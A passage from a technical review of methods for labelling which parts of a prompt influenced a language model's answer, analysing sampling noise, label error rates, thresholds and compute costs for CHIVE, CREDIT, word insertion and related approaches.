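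Good guesses therefore reduce noise as well as cost. If half of the candidates mattered, only about 4% of the "influential" labels would be false. If a program instead deleted each sentence of a 98-sentence document in turn and resampled, and only two sentences mattered, about two-thirds of those labels would be false. CHIVE's investigator proposes only causes that it considers promising, so its rate of false labels is probably much closer to 4%.

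The 4% figure is also specific to a behaviour that occurs half the time. With ten responses, it falls to 2.6% at a true rate of 70% and to 0.1% at 90%.

However, CHIVE's procedure can raise the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues calculate the baseline from the same responses that made the investigator notice the behaviour, so some behaviours get through screening because they happened to be common in that batch. Suppose a behaviour has a true rate of 30% but appears in six of the first ten responses. An edit with no effect then has a 15% chance of appearing to cause a drop of at least 50 points, because the behaviour may occur at most once in the next ten responses. Every edit in the investigation is compared with the same baseline, so one unlucky batch can produce several false labels. Drawing ten new responses to the original prompt after screening would remove this bias and take little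 compute. The reproducibility filter should catch some of these errors in the evaluation sets, but the researchers don't describe applying it to the training data.

Small effects take many more responses to detect. A researcher would need about 40 responses with the travel guide and 40 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting its effect on Lisbon (30% to 60%) at the usual 5% significance level. A change from 50% to 60% would require nearly 400 of each. A 3-point change around 50%, similar in size to the average bias that Arcuschin and colleagues found, would require more than 4,000 of each. Labelling individual loan decisions for influences that small would be impractical.

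### Four answers in CREDIT

Suppose the model agrees with a user's suggestion but would give the same answer half the time without it. The number of matches among CREDIT's four answers then follows the same odds as four coin tosses:

- at most one match (influential): 5/16, or 31%
- at least three matches (non-influential): 5/16, or 31%
- exactly two matches (unscored): 6/16, or 38%

For an evenly balanced question, the label is close to random. Such questions seem uncommon in Zhou and colleagues' data, where only 1% to 6% of user suggestions were unscored. Even if every unscored suggestion came from an evenly balanced question, such questions would account for at most about 16% of the suggestions. Most of the questions are trivia, which a model usually either can or can't answer.

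Zhou and colleagues estimated how many labels would change if they drew the four answers again. They simulated plausible values for the model's true match rate from the number of matches for each suggestion, drew four new answers at that rate, and relabelled the suggestion. Between 97% and 98% of the labels stayed the same, as did about 95% of those where the model had agreed with the suggestion. A predictor that reproduced the original labels perfectly would have a balanced accuracy of 0.95 to 0.97 on the new ones, so chance errors in the labels explain only a small part of CREDIT's remaining mistakes.

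The labels were also checked by drawing eight answers with each suggestion and eight without it. For responses labelled influential, the suggestion raised the rate of the suggested answer by an average of 82 percentage points in the untrained model and 86 in the trained one. For responses labelled non-influential, it still raised the rate by 7 to 9 points. The thresholds therefore detect large effects well but miss some small ones, which are labelled non-influential.

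At this level of sampling noise, deciding whether two answers match adds just as much error. Exact string matching fails on wordy answers, and relabelling the training data with a language-model judge changed 3% to 4% of the influence labels. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 88% of the answers in a sample chosen to include both verdicts. Drawing eight answers instead of four would not settle whether "rain" and "raindrops" count as the same answer.

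### Why one answer was nearly enough

Zhou and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on labels based on one answer given without the supplied information. Its balanced accuracy on the test set was 0.83, compared with 0.86 when the labels were based on four such answers. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.03 to 0.09, so using four answers could be noticeably better or make no difference.

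This is partly because a single answer was already a good measure on these questions. Labels based on one answer matched those based on four with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, although that figure is inflated because the one answer was among the four. The result is therefore weak evidence that a single answer would be enough for open-ended conversations, where behaviours often occur at intermediate rates.

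Training can also average out random errors. Consider a group of cases that look alike to the model, and let *q* be the share in which the factor really had influence. If the test wrongly flags a share e₀ of the non-influential cases and misses a share e₁ of the influential ones, the share labelled influential is

e₀ + (1 − e₀ − e₁) q

With e₀ = 0.04 and e₁ = 0.10, the share of positive labels in a group rises from 0.04 when *q* is 0 to 0.90 when *q* is 1. A model that learns these shares will be a little less confident than it should be, but it will still rank the groups correctly because correct labels outnumber wrong ones in each group. Guo and colleagues' models likewise tolerated random errors in up to 30% of their labels.

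An evaluation has no such protection, because every wrong label counts against a correct prediction. In the example of 1,000 candidates, the test labels 126 candidates influential, 90 of them correctly, and 874 non-influential, 864 of them correctly. A perfect predictor would score

½ (90/126 + 864/874) ≈ 0.85

A developer who saw that score would think the predictor made many mistakes. This is a good reason to use more responses for evaluation than for training, as CHIVE does.

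Averaging works only if the errors are unrelated to anything the model can recognize. If a judge regularly treats a shorter name for the same thing as a different answer, the model can learn to report an influence whenever the suggestion is worded unusually. Examples can also share errors. CREDIT reuses its four answers for several kinds of information, so an unlucky set can mislabel all of them in the same direction. The model still sees thousands of other questions, but there are fewer independent measurements than training examples.

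### Discarded effects and hidden near-ties

Dropping uncertain cases makes the remaining labels cleaner, but it also removes many moderate influences from the training data. In the table of invented edits, an edit that lowers the rate from 70% to 30% gets no label 48% of the time with ten responses and 74% of the time with thirty. The share rises with more responses because the true effect falls between CHIVE's two thresholds. The model is therefore trained mostly on edits with a very large effect or almost none, and an evaluation built with the same thresholds doesn't measure how well it handles moderate effects.

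The selection can also let a model learn to spot some false claims without knowing anything about the cause. Each claim states the baseline rate, and if that rate is 40%, no edit can lower it by 50 points, so a claim about an edit that would plainly make the behaviour rarer must be false. Matching true and false claims on their baseline rates would remove this shortcut.

Zhou and colleagues tested stricter thresholds for CREDIT. A suggestion that the model adopted counted as influential only if none of the four answers matched it, and as non-influential only if all four did. These thresholds kept 87% to 94% of the scored cases and raised CREDIT's balanced accuracy by 0.02 to 0.04. The model had not changed, so the higher score came from leaving out cases that were harder or less reliably labelled.

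The measured rates that *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* uses as targets are noisy too. A rate measured from ten responses has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, but training with a squared-error reward can average out such errors.

The word-insertion method hides the uncertain cases instead. Cheah and colleagues use deterministic answers, so repeating the test should give the same label. Repeatability is not the same as accuracy, though, as three invented insertions show:

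| Probability of A without the word | Probability of A with the word | Change | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 49% | 2 points | Influential |
| 95% | 55% | 40 points | Non-influential |
| 95% | 5% | 90 points | Influential |

The labels correctly record whether an insertion changed the most probable answer, but not how much it changed the probabilities. A user who receives sampled answers would hardly notice an insertion that tips a near-tie, but would often notice one that shifts the probabilities a lot. Near-ties also change most easily, so the search for enough insertions that change a decision probably collects more near-ties than a random sample would contain. Recording the probabilities of the answer options would distinguish these cases with almost no extra computation, since the model calculates them anyway.

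Hase and Potts mostly use deterministic answers as well, so their planted-cue labels have the same blind spot.

### What CHIVE costs

Karvonen and colleagues published the cost of Claude Opus 4.6, which screened the behaviours, ran the experiments and judged the results.

| Purpose of the data | Screening | Investigation | Verification | All three stages | Number of investigations | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
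| Evaluation | $0.20 | $0.96 | $0.75 | about $1.90 | 1,736 | $3,300 |
| Training | $0.08 | $0.70 | $0.15 | about $0.90 | 28,330 | $26,000 |

These prices exclude computation for the target model, which the researchers ran on their own servers. The published breakdown covers only Opus, so the prices also appear to exclude the cost of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reads every response.

The extra cost of evaluation data comes mostly from verification, where five judges each read the whole record. The researchers think one judge would probably be enough, which would reduce the total to about $1.30. Caching, which stores and reuses the earlier part of each investigation, cuts the cost of the investigation stage from about $2.60 to $0.96.

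An investigation can yield up to four claims, but many yield fewer. The 36,824 training claims for Qwen3-8B came from about 22,000 of the training investigations, at roughly 55 cents of Opus time per claim. In the Gemma evaluation, the 1,294 final claims cost $3,300, or about $2.55 each, not counting the cost of writing and filtering them.

The cost of running the target model is harder to estimate, but its responses are easy to count. A training investigation needs ten responses to the original prompt and ten to each of five to eight edits, or 60 to 90 in total. An evaluation investigation needs 330 to 480. Before these experiments, the evaluation run also drew 30 responses to each of its 4,714 prompts, more than 141,000 responses, and most of those prompts led to no usable investigation.

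A cheaper model could serve as the investigator. Karvonen and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-397B produced successful investigations for less than 10% of the cost of Opus, though they give no exact price because they ran the model themselves. But if a weaker investigator guesses wrong more often, a larger share of its "influential" labels will be false, by the same reasoning as in the calculation with 1,000 candidates.

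### Model calls for the other methods

CREDIT takes much less compute per label because it uses one set of answers for many examples. It has at most 7,492 training questions, so labelling them takes fewer than 30,000 answers, or about one for each of Qwen3-8B's 27,498 training examples. This count excludes generating the responses to be labelled and judging the matches. Checking influence directly for every user would take four extra answers per check, or eight if the prompt contained two competing pieces of information. All the paper's experiments, including discarded runs, took about 650 GPU-hours.

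Word insertion needs only two decisions per label, plus those for insertions that the researchers try and reject. Reinforcement learning takes more compute. A training run that generates 16 explanations for each of 6,000 examples, or 96,000 in total, takes about 60 hours on one consumer graphics card.

Counterfactual Simulation Training needs at least two responses per pair of questions when cues are planted and 17 when questions are generated, not counting any rewriting. It makes new labels in every round of training, which takes several times as much compute as making labels once beforehand.

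Arcuschin and colleagues tested each concept on 766 to 2,500 applications, with one decision on each of two edited versions of each application. A concept tested to the end therefore required 1,532 to 5,000 decisions and a similar number of edits. Stopping early on clear successes and hopeless cases saved about a third of the calls overall.

ContextCite makes 32 to 256 calls to cover every sentence of the context. These calls only recalculate probabilities, which takes less compute than generating new answers. SelfCite needs two such calculations for each distinct list of citations, or about ten per statement.

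The table counts calls to the model whose behaviour the labels describe. It leaves out calls to judges, simulators and editing models.

| Source of candidates | Test | Calls | Main error | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences of a document (ContextCite, SelfCite) | Delete sentences and recalculate the probability of the response | 32 to 256 per response, or about 10 per statement | Misses causes that aren't sentences, and duplicated facts if it deletes only one copy | Better and worse citations |
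| Supplied information with a known answer (Zhou and colleagues) | Answer again without it | 4 per question, shared between kinds of information | Near-random labels for evenly balanced questions | Corrected final line |
| Inserted words and opinions (Cheah and colleagues) | Compare single decisions with and without the insertion | 2 per insertion | Treats near-ties as strong influences and misses large changes that don't flip the decision | Reward for mentioning only influential insertions |
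| Questions written by a model (Hase and Potts) | Predict the new answer from the old reasoning | At least 17 per pair of questions | Cannot tell which change mattered | Rewritten reasoning |
| An investigator's guesses (Karvonen and colleagues) | Edit the prompt and resample | 60 to 90 per training investigation | Misses causes nobody guessed, and mislabels some edits by chance | Predictions about edits, or written explanations |
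| Concepts proposed for a whole task (Arcuschin and colleagues) | Strengthen and weaken the concept in many cases | 1,532 to 5,000 per concept | Average effect doesn't label one decision | None published; could supply candidates |
| Attribution scores | Calculate gradients, or alter the input many times | From one pass with gradients to 500 altered inputs for LIME | Methods disagree about what mattered | Naming the top word, or choosing which edits to test |
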